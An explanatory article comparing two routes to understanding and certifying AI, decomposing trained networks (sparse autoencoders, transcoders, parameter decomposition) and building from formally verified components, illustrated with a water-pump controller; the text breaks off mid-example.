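# Taking trained AI models apart or building systems from verified components: two routes to understanding and certifying AI

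## What are the two routes, and what would each have to show?

Most advanced AI systems today are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers can observe what these systems do, but they usually cannot explain why or rule out that a system will one day do something else. Two research programmes try to supply reasons that an outsider can check. In the decomposition route, researchers break an already trained model into parts and work out what each part does. In the composition route, engineers build a system from components that have been verified separately, and derive the system's safety from that of the components.

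Suppose an AI sets the motor speed of a water pump. The pump's outlet pipe can take 10 bar, and the plant's owner wants to know whether the pressure can ever go higher.

On the decomposition route, a researcher would search the trained controller for the parts that respond to high pressure. She would trace how those parts lower the motor speed, then switch them off and see whether the speed stays up. To answer the owner's question, she would have to show that these parts cause the slowdown and that nothing else in the model can raise the speed on some input she never examined.

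On the composition route, an engineer might leave the controller unchanged and put a simple cut-off between it and the motor. The cut-off stops the motor at once whenever the gauge reads 9 bar or more. Suppose the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar, the pressure cannot rise by more than 0.5 bar between two readings, and it does not rise at all while the motor is off. If the gauge reads less than 9 bar, the true pressure is below 9.2 bar and will be below 9.7 at the next reading. If the gauge reads 9 or more, the motor stops and the pressure rises no further. A system that starts below 9.7 bar therefore stays below 9.7 bar, whatever the AI does. The engineer still has to show that the assumptions are true of this gauge and this pipe, and that nothing else can raise the pressure, such as a valve slamming shut downstream. Engineers write down each component's assumptions and guarantees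 as a contract. The engineer should also check that the owner's requirement is the right one, because a pump that never runs would also keep the pressure within the limit.

### What is inside a neural network

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph in which every node performs a small operation on numbers and passes the result on. The nodes, or neurons, usually form an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most popular function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are called activations.

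Suppose the pump's controller is a very small network with two hidden neurons, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 5), where x is a gauge reading between 0 and 10 bar. It sets the motor speed to 10A − 20B percent. This network is simple enough to understand from its formula. The speed rises to 50% at 5 bar, then falls to zero at 10 bar because B is active above 5 bar.

This kind of reading stops working for networks with millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network, since they know every weight and can compute any activation, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that this description is too long, because people understand a thing when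 they have a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the compression methods of the time could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

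Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that if a network's skill consists mostly of a large number of particular facts about the world, there may be no short explanation that also reproduces what the network does. They acknowledged that this might be wrong. The decomposition route is a bet that it is wrong, or at least that single behaviours have short explanations even if whole models do not.

### Several concepts in one neuron

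The obvious way to take a network apart, neuron by neuron, fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual example from vision, repeated in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on the context.

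The leading explanation is superposition. Researchers call a pattern of activity a feature if they think it represents one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can hold more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, with the directions almost at right angles to each other. The network would then behave like a compressed copy of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single feature.

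*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) introduces superposition with colours. With two neurons, red can be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), and purple, which is both at once, (1, 1). A third independent colour, such as green, has no neuron left to itself. But three directions fit in the plane if they stand 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a wheel. The reading for each colour is how far the activity extends along its spoke. When red alone is active, the red spoke reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers red exactly. When red and green are active together, each reads only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at the same time, a condition called sparsity, and the network can tolerate some interference.

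Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as a possible cause of some polysemanticity. The main evidence comes from deliberately tiny networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, such networks formed both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons. Real models show a similar mixture. In the vision model InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and in language models, neurons in early layers are often extremely polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses more doubt about whether the exact geometry of the toy networks carries over to real models.

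*From Approximation to Emergence* identifies rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Dangerous pressure in a well-run plant is both rare and safety-critical, so nobody can tell from the theory whether training will have put it in superposition or given it a cleaner direction. Researchers on the decomposition route have therefore mostly stopped treating the neuron as the unit of analysis, and search for the feature directions themselves with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

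### Specifications, proofs and bounds

The composition route starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system or component must do or must never do. For a network, it usually consists of a condition that picks out a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have for all of them, as in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). For the two-neuron controller, the specification could be that the speed is at most 25% whenever the gauge reads between 9 and 10 bar.

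Formal verification means proving such a statement for every input in the set. There are infinitely many readings between 9 and 10, so they can't be tested one by one, but a proof can cover them all by using ranges. For these readings, neuron A lies between 9 and 10 and neuron B between 4 and 5. The speed, 10A − 20B, is then at most 10 × 10 − 20 × 4 = 20%, so the specification holds.

The 20% figure is a sound bound, meaning that the true value provably never exceeds it. The real maximum is 10%, at a reading of 9 bar. The calculation overshoots because it pairs the largest A with the smallest B, which never occur on the same input. Over the full range from 0 to 10 bar, the same method gives an upper bound of 100%. That bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because no motor runs faster than 100% anyway.

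Verification programs have three possible answers because their bounds can be loose. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists them as holds, violated and unknown. If the limit on the controller is tightened to 5%, the specification is violated, and a reading of 9 bar, which gives 10%, is a counterexample. If the limit is tightened only to 15%, the bound of 20% is too loose to show whether the specification holds. Splitting the range in two gives bounds of 15% on readings from 9 to 9.5 bar and 10% on readings from 9.5 to 10, which shows that it holds. A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" wrongly, and complete if it never has to answer "unknown". Completeness is much harder to achieve on a large network.

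The two half-ranges with their bounds also form a small certificate, an object that a third party can check to confirm that the specification holds. Checking it takes a minute of arithmetic and doesn't require trusting the person or program that found it. Certificates matter because verification programs have bugs. When one verifier reports success and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the report is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with test networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reports success on them must be faulty.

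Albarghouthi considers full functional correctness an unrealistic goal for most neural network tasks, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. People can specify narrower properties, such as that a small change to an image does not change its label, that a factory robot stays under a speed limit, or that a collision-avoidance system turns the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

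Some tasks allow more to be proved. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) defined correctness using a set of states of the world and an observation process that turns each state into the network's input. (For the pump, the state would be the true pressure and the observation process would be the gauge.) They divided the states and inputs into finitely many tiles and bounded both the right answer and the network's answer on each tile, which gave an upper limit on the network's error for every input of interest. The guarantee covers only the states that someone included in the set.

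### Testing, estimating, proving

Testing the controller on 1,000 gauge readings shows only what it does on those readings. If a tester instead draws 3,000 readings at random from ordinary operation and sees no violations, she can state with 95% confidence that violations occur on fewer than 0.1% of readings. At one reading per second, a rate of 0.1% would still allow about 86 violations a day. The estimate also applies only while operation resembles the sample, so it doesn't cover a new season's demand or deliberate tampering with the gauge.

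A proof covers every input in the stated set, however rare or malicious, but no inputs outside it. Some verifiers prove limits on the probability of a bad output under a stated distribution of inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) distinguishes these verifiers from methods that are only "probably sound", whose verdicts may be wrong.

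### Understanding and certifying are different achievements

An explanation can describe a mechanism correctly and still leave out the quantity that safety depends on. The explanation of the small controller was that neuron B switches on above 5 bar and pulls the speed down. If we change one weight so that the speed is 10A − 12B, that explanation is still correct, because the speed still falls above 5 bar. But at 9 bar the motor now runs at 42%, which violates the requirement of at most 25%.

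It is just as easy to prove something about a system without understanding it. The interval calculation needed no idea of what neuron B is for, and a computer could have done it for a network that nobody understands. The cut-off argument didn't require looking at the network at all. But such proofs don't cover anything the specification omits. If the controller also wears out the bearings by changing speed every second, a proof about pressure will not reveal it, but someone who studies the mechanism might notice. Evidence for one of these goals is therefore weak evidence for the other, and anyone told that an AI system is "interpretable" or "verified" still needs to ask exactly what was explained or proved.

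### Where the routes came from

The decomposition route grew out of work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. The project that followed, published in the online journal Distill, set out to examine InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The model has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to attempt this. The work later moved on to language models under the name mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the binary file and the network's architecture as the machine that runs it. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, did not begin as source code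 that a person wrote to be read.

The composition route comes from software verification and the engineering of safety-critical systems. Albarghouthi traces program proofs back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a routine for computing factorials was correct. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a small statement about each and combined these statements into a proof about the whole program. Proofs about programs still largely follow this method, and so does the argument about the pump.

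### The Singapore Consensus

Both routes appear in an international list, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It sets out what more than 100 people from academia, industry and government agreed on when they met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and it was released that May as a living document. The 2025 edition listed three directions under a heading for safety guaranteed by design.

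Verifiable program synthesis means distilling part of what a network has learned into formally verified code. Like the decomposition route, it starts from a trained model, but it produces a component that the composition route can use. It limits the system to what can be written as code. For example, a physicist could program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. World models with formal guarantees are verifiable descriptions of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. They play the same role as the assumptions about the pipe in the pump argument. The Consensus acknowledged that these models remain hard to construct. Compositional verification builds systems from smaller verified components, with a chain of proofs that runs from the hardware upward. The guarantees could also cover only some modules of a system,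 which would still leave people with less to control by hand.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was more reserved. It combines the three directions into one paragraph on quantitative verification and describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. It keeps the goal of assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

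The 2025 edition credited mechanistic interpretability with a unique ability to assess what goes on inside a model. Casper and colleagues still list unique ways of identifying deception among its advantages and report that some developers now use it to supplement alignment evaluations. But they find it unclear how much practical value it adds over simpler methods. Both editions conclude that current techniques for proving how frontier models behave cannot provide strong assurance.

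## How is a trained model taken apart, and how faithful are the parts?

Researchers usually take a trained model apart in four steps. They choose the units to divide it into, label each unit with what it seems to respond to, trace how the units influence one another, and test the resulting account by changing units while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same procedure, with researchers returning to find better units or labels when a test fails. Most of the problems so far have come from the first step, choosing the units.

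### Why layers, heads and neurons are poor units

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token separately.

These parts don't have one job each. Layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to span several of them. A head can do several unrelated things or share one task with other heads. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

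Patterns across many neurons are the next candidate. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis can find these patterns, but no more of them than there are neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model has more features than neurons, so these methods must miss some. Researchers therefore turned to sparse dictionaries, which have no such limit.

### Sparse autoencoders

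A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. It takes an activation x, a list of n numbers from one place in the model, and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The list z is much longer than x, often 32 times as long, and researchers call each number in it a latent. Each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in the model's activity. The second line therefore rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, and the columns of D together form the dictionary. The standard training objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise the average of

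‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The columns of D normally have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

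A dictionary can recover more features than there are neurons, as in the colour example from the previous section. There, two neurons carry three features, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). If only one colour is active at a time, every activation lies along one of these three directions. A dictionary with one entry per direction reconstructs every activation exactly. The penalty for an activation of length 1 is then λ, the lowest possible for an exact reconstruction, so training should tend to find the three true features.

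Suppose that red and green often appear together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Describing it as red plus green gives a sparsity penalty of 2. If the dictionary has room for a fourth entry that points in the direction of the sum, the penalty for the same activation is only 1, with no reconstruction error. Training will then favour a "red-and-green" entry, although this activation was made from two separate features. A combined entry also reduces the penalty when the two features are at right angles instead of 120 degrees apart, from 2 to 1.41.

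The objective can reward a description that differs from how the activation arose, and something similar happens in real dictionaries. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a latent for cats with separate ones for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. In feature absorption, a latent for words that begin with "e" doesn't activate on "elephant" because a latent for that word activates instead.

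### Labelling the latents and testing the labels

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents or more, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, collected up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a latent and had a model write a short description of the latent from them. A second model was given only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and had to identify which ones did. The interpretability score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

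A good score shows that the label predicts when the latent is active, but showing that the model uses the latent takes an intervention. In one standard test, researchers take the latents for the word "Paris", overwrite some of them with the values they have for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

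Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features far more interpretable, and switching a feature on by hand changed the model's output in predictable ways. The company then thought the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field still had no satisfying definition of a feature.

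### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but doesn't explain how the model got from one point to the next. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output y from the MLP's input x.

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the same sparsity penalty. The transcoder approximates the computation of a whole block of neurons, rather than a single activation as the autoencoder does. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each latent contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

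Anthropic's researchers built attribution graphs on cross-layer transcoders in 2025. Each graph covers a single prompt. The latents active on that prompt are nodes, and arrows show how much each one contributed to later latents and to the output. The researchers held the attention patterns at their values on that prompt to keep these contributions simple sums.

The two-neuron pump controller, which sets the motor speed to 10A − 20B percent, is a small example. At a gauge reading of 9 bar, A is 9 and B is 4, so the graph has an arrow of +90 from A to the motor speed and one of −80 from B, which add up to 10%. If a transcoder reproduces this controller imperfectly and its latents add up to 20%, the researchers add an error node of −10 so that the graph still gives the real controller's speed.

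Error nodes make the totals correct but don't explain what the dictionary missed. They contain "everything else", as Sharkey and colleagues put it, so an explanation that runs through one stops there. Researchers can predict much of the error from the original activation, so it isn't just noise, and the dictionaries seem to miss some structure systematically. The error can also be large. When OpenAI's researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but at the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every example would just list the data.

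Even an attribution graph without any error is not enough on its own to compute a model's output, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The graph records how much one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them. For example, the pump's graph for 9 bar doesn't show that B switches off below 5 bar, so someone who had seen only that graph could not have predicted the graph for 3 bar, which has a single arrow, +30 from A. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues still find such graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows, and use them in their own work.

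### Do two runs find the same features?

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the matches as similar as possible overall, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular).

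In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two separately trained autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real counterpart in the other run.

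This matters most if researchers hope to list every feature of a model and check that none represents, say, lying. When a third of the latents in a dictionary appear in no other run, failing to find a lying feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

Autoencoders trained with the penalty described above had more latents in common than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%. The overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as one of several practical ways to divide up a model's activity.

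### Would a random network pass the same tests?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers. In many settings, the label scores and reconstruction scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. A good measure should score the random models' latents far lower, because those models have learned nothing. Only a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared scored around chance.

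This is probably because text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are rare. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), which keeps the strengths a₁ and a₂ but changes the directions. Random weights can therefore pass the text's structure on to the autoencoder without computing anything interesting. Heap and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks but left open how much of their main result it explains.

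They also found a difference that the usual scores had not shown. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the randomised models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a high average label score can't show that autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

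Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test in 2026 by keeping the model and randomising the autoencoder. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the rest almost none. So an autoencoder can recover the features, but its reconstruction score did not show whether it had. Missing rare features is a problem for safety because they may be the ones that matter most.

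On activations from real language models, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on edits like the Paris one.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the restricted directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, so training could still choose up to 36% of their squared length. When the random directions were completely frozen, one standard design explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and another scored at most 0.62 on the edits, compared with about 0.73 when fully trained. Learning the directions does help, but the usual measures show this less clearly than their users had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present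 their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Are the features useful?

The features might still help with a practical task, whether or not they are the true ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that were unlike those in the training data. They compared a detector that relied on a few autoencoder latents with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, fitted to labelled examples. The autoencoder-based detector did worse than the probe, although it should have carried over better to unfamiliar prompts if the autoencoder had isolated a clean concept of harmful intent. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

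Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a broader set of probing tasks. Simple methods without autoencoders also gave similar results in finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, where autoencoders had looked promising. In one case, a single latent had been more accurate than a dataset's official labels. The paper left open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

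Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the DeepMind team's reading of its experiment. He argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. He also argued that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where nobody has labelled data that isolates the problem, because a probe needs such data. For example, he and his colleagues had removed a gender bias from a system that guesses people's professions, without using any data labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task had been easier than it looked.

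A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one reason the team changed course. Other practical attempts had failed, defects such as absorption kept appearing, and the few successes seemed contrived or were useful only for suggesting hypotheses. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Marks had always treated autoencoders as a rough clustering tool and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model should expect less.

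Marks is right that the experiment can't show that the features are false, but it is a fair test of their usefulness. Where good labelled data exists, a method that needs a large dictionary should outperform one that needs only a single weighted sum. So far, the dictionary method mostly hasn't.

### Splitting the weights instead

Autoencoders and transcoders learn from a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition splits its weights, which define the operations the network performs on those activations. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version divided a network into components that each had as many numbers as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix separately into very simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues developed the method further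 in 2026 and applied it for the first time to a complete, though small, language model.

Their method writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far its input extends along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For every token, a second network estimates each piece's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that few pieces count as important on any token, and also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed.

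This last requirement must hold when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. Two pieces with equal and opposite effects on the output can be removed together without changing it, even though each piece affects it. The stricter rule also excludes a decomposition with a separate piece for each training example, which could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without showing how the model works. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimisation procedure picks to disrupt the output as much as it can.

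Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and the model uses an average of 205 per token. When they repeated the decomposition, allowing between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents grew with the size of the dictionary. This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can avoid feature splitting. The pieces also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

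One of their case studies uses all four steps. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, two pieces of the attention weights were active on nearly every token, and their interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing other pieces of the same matrix made little difference. Studying only the best-known "previous token head" would therefore have revealed just part of the mechanism.

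The pieces are still only partly faithful to the original model. With all of them in place, the model predicts text almost as well as the original. With only the pieces that count as important for each token, it does as well as the original did after about 12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for such combinations and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would be too much to ask, since a strong enough search can add up harmless noise from many unimportant pieces, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

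Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to change the model by hand. They found a piece that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and rewrote its output direction so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked but had some side effects. A small conventional add-on trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen a task that suited their own method. An add-on trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but larger ones on the model's behaviour elsewhere. They think manual edits are most promising where labelled examples are hard to get, much as Marks does for interpretability in general.

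## Does a trained network have separable parts, and can training create them?

Software engineers want to take networks apart so that they can reuse, replace or repair one module at a time, as they do with ordinary programs. In 2020 Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan published a method that splits a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) into one module per class. A network that recognises the ten digits would become ten modules, each of which only detects whether an image shows its own digit.

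According to their lab's overview, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), engineers can reuse and swap these modules without retraining and still match the original network's accuracy. Later papers extended the idea to convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process text in sequence. With the recurrent version, engineers can give a translation model a new language by adding a module.

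### Equal accuracy can hide changed behaviour

Researchers in this line of work judged a split mainly by its accuracy on test data. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that this test is too weak, because two equally accurate classifiers can have different boundaries between classes.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the pump's pressure "normal" below 8 bar and "high" from 8 bar upwards, but a modular copy switches at 8.5 bar. If only 2 of 1,000 test readings lie between 8 and 8.5 bar, the copy is still 99.8% accurate. But it mislabels every reading in that range as "normal", just where the operator most needs the warning.

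Accuracy can even stay the same. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, with no errors in common, both are 90% accurate but disagree on 200 inputs.

The decision boundary is where the label switches, which is 8 bar in the example. In general, it consists of all inputs for which an arbitrarily small change can alter the label. Lee and colleagues therefore compare a network with its modular copy near this boundary.

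### A stricter test for a split

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Nobody can easily compute how far an input is from the boundary, so Lee and colleagues use the margin instead, which is the highest score minus the second highest. They take the 20% of test inputs with the smallest margins and set three conditions:

- On these inputs, the original network and the recombined modules give different labels at most 10% of the time.
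- For any two modules, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most 0.5.
- Every module leaves out at least 30% of the network's units.

A full copy of the network for each class would pass without the limits on overlap and size, and almost any arbitrary cut would pass without the limit on disagreement. Lee and colleagues call the three conditions a contract. Their contract compares the whole modular copy with the original but, unlike the contracts in the composition route, doesn't state what any single module assumes or guarantees.

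To search for a split, they start with one full copy of the network per class. They generate extra inputs close to the boundary by altering an input until its label changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the two versions. For each copy, they train a mask that switches off half of the units and leaves the weights unchanged. The module with the highest score determines the final label.

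### One pass in two language tasks

Lee and colleagues tried this on BERT-small, a language model, with two text-sorting tasks, DBPedia-14 (14 classes of encyclopedia entries) and AG News (4 classes of news articles). They also tried existing pruning methods, which remove the parts of a network that seem least useful. One of these, Wanda, ranks weights by their size and the activity that passes through them.

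| Task | Method | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Trained masks, all units equal at the start | 0.0521 | 0.36 |
| AG News | Trained masks, all units equal at the start | 0.2125 | 0.40 |
| DBPedia-14 | Trained masks, large weights favoured at the start | 0.1272 | 0.92 |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.0097 | 0.99 |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole units | 0.3795 | 0.99 |

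Only the split in the top row passes. Correcting for sampling error at 95% confidence raises its disagreement from 0.052 to 0.064, still within the limit. When Wanda removed individual weights, the copy agreed with the original almost perfectly, but its modules were 99% the same, so nothing had been separated.

The AG News results show why the choice of test inputs matters. The modules disagreed with the original model on 21% of the low-margin articles. If they agreed on all the others, the disagreements would make up only about 4% of all articles, which a comparison of overall accuracy could easily miss.

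The split that passed is also not a clean separation. Each module keeps half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.33. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 is 0.36, which means that the two most similar modules share about 53% of their units. The modules are not copies of one another, but the network doesn't have a separate region for each class. Some modules also perform poorly on their own. The worst one disagreed with the original on 51% of its low-margin inputs, and the overall result was good only because other modules compensated when their scores were compared, so an engineer who wanted to reuse that module alone could not rely on the overall figure.

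Lee and colleagues also tested two image models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Both failed because masks that preserved the labels overlapped almost completely, and masks that separated the modules changed too many labels. The paper gives no disagreement figures for either model.

Lee and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language transformers largely preserve their boundaries when split, whereas vision models may have intrinsic barriers. The evidence for the claim about language transformers is one small model that passed on one of two tasks, and they note that the tasks differ in too many ways to show why it passed on only one. The claim about vision models is also too strong, since a failed search for a split doesn't prove that none exists. On DBPedia-14, the same network passed or failed depending on how the search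 started, so the result depends partly on the search method.

The introduction also claims that a successful split makes verification much more scalable. The paper contains no verification experiment, and its closing sections leave this link to future work. The benefit may be small, because the final label depends on which of the 14 scores is highest. A proof about the label would usually have to cover all 14 modules, which together have seven times as many units as the original network. A proof about the score for a single class could still take less computation.

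### Compression as the measure of a good split

The limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 are reasonable but hand-picked. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, look for a more general way to compare splits. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, to describe a model at two levels: a wiring diagram of parts and connections, and the function that each part computes.

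An interpretation then consists of two mappings into human terms. One gives an explanation to each part of the diagram, and the other gives an explanation to each function. The two must agree, so that for every part

explanation of the part = explanation of the function it computes

In the two-neuron pump controller, neuron B computes max(0, x − 5), which is active above 5 bar. If someone labels B "active above 8 bar" in the diagram, the two mappings conflict and the label is wrong. Researchers who use only the functions may give the same explanation to two models that reach the same outputs in different ways, and those who use only the diagram may attach labels without checking them against what the parts do.

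Agreement alone is easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" is a correct explanation of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets this requirement. They measure length as the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the contents of the parts, plus the amount of explanation a person needs to understand those contents.

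Their worked example is a classifier that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and 3 parts and connections:

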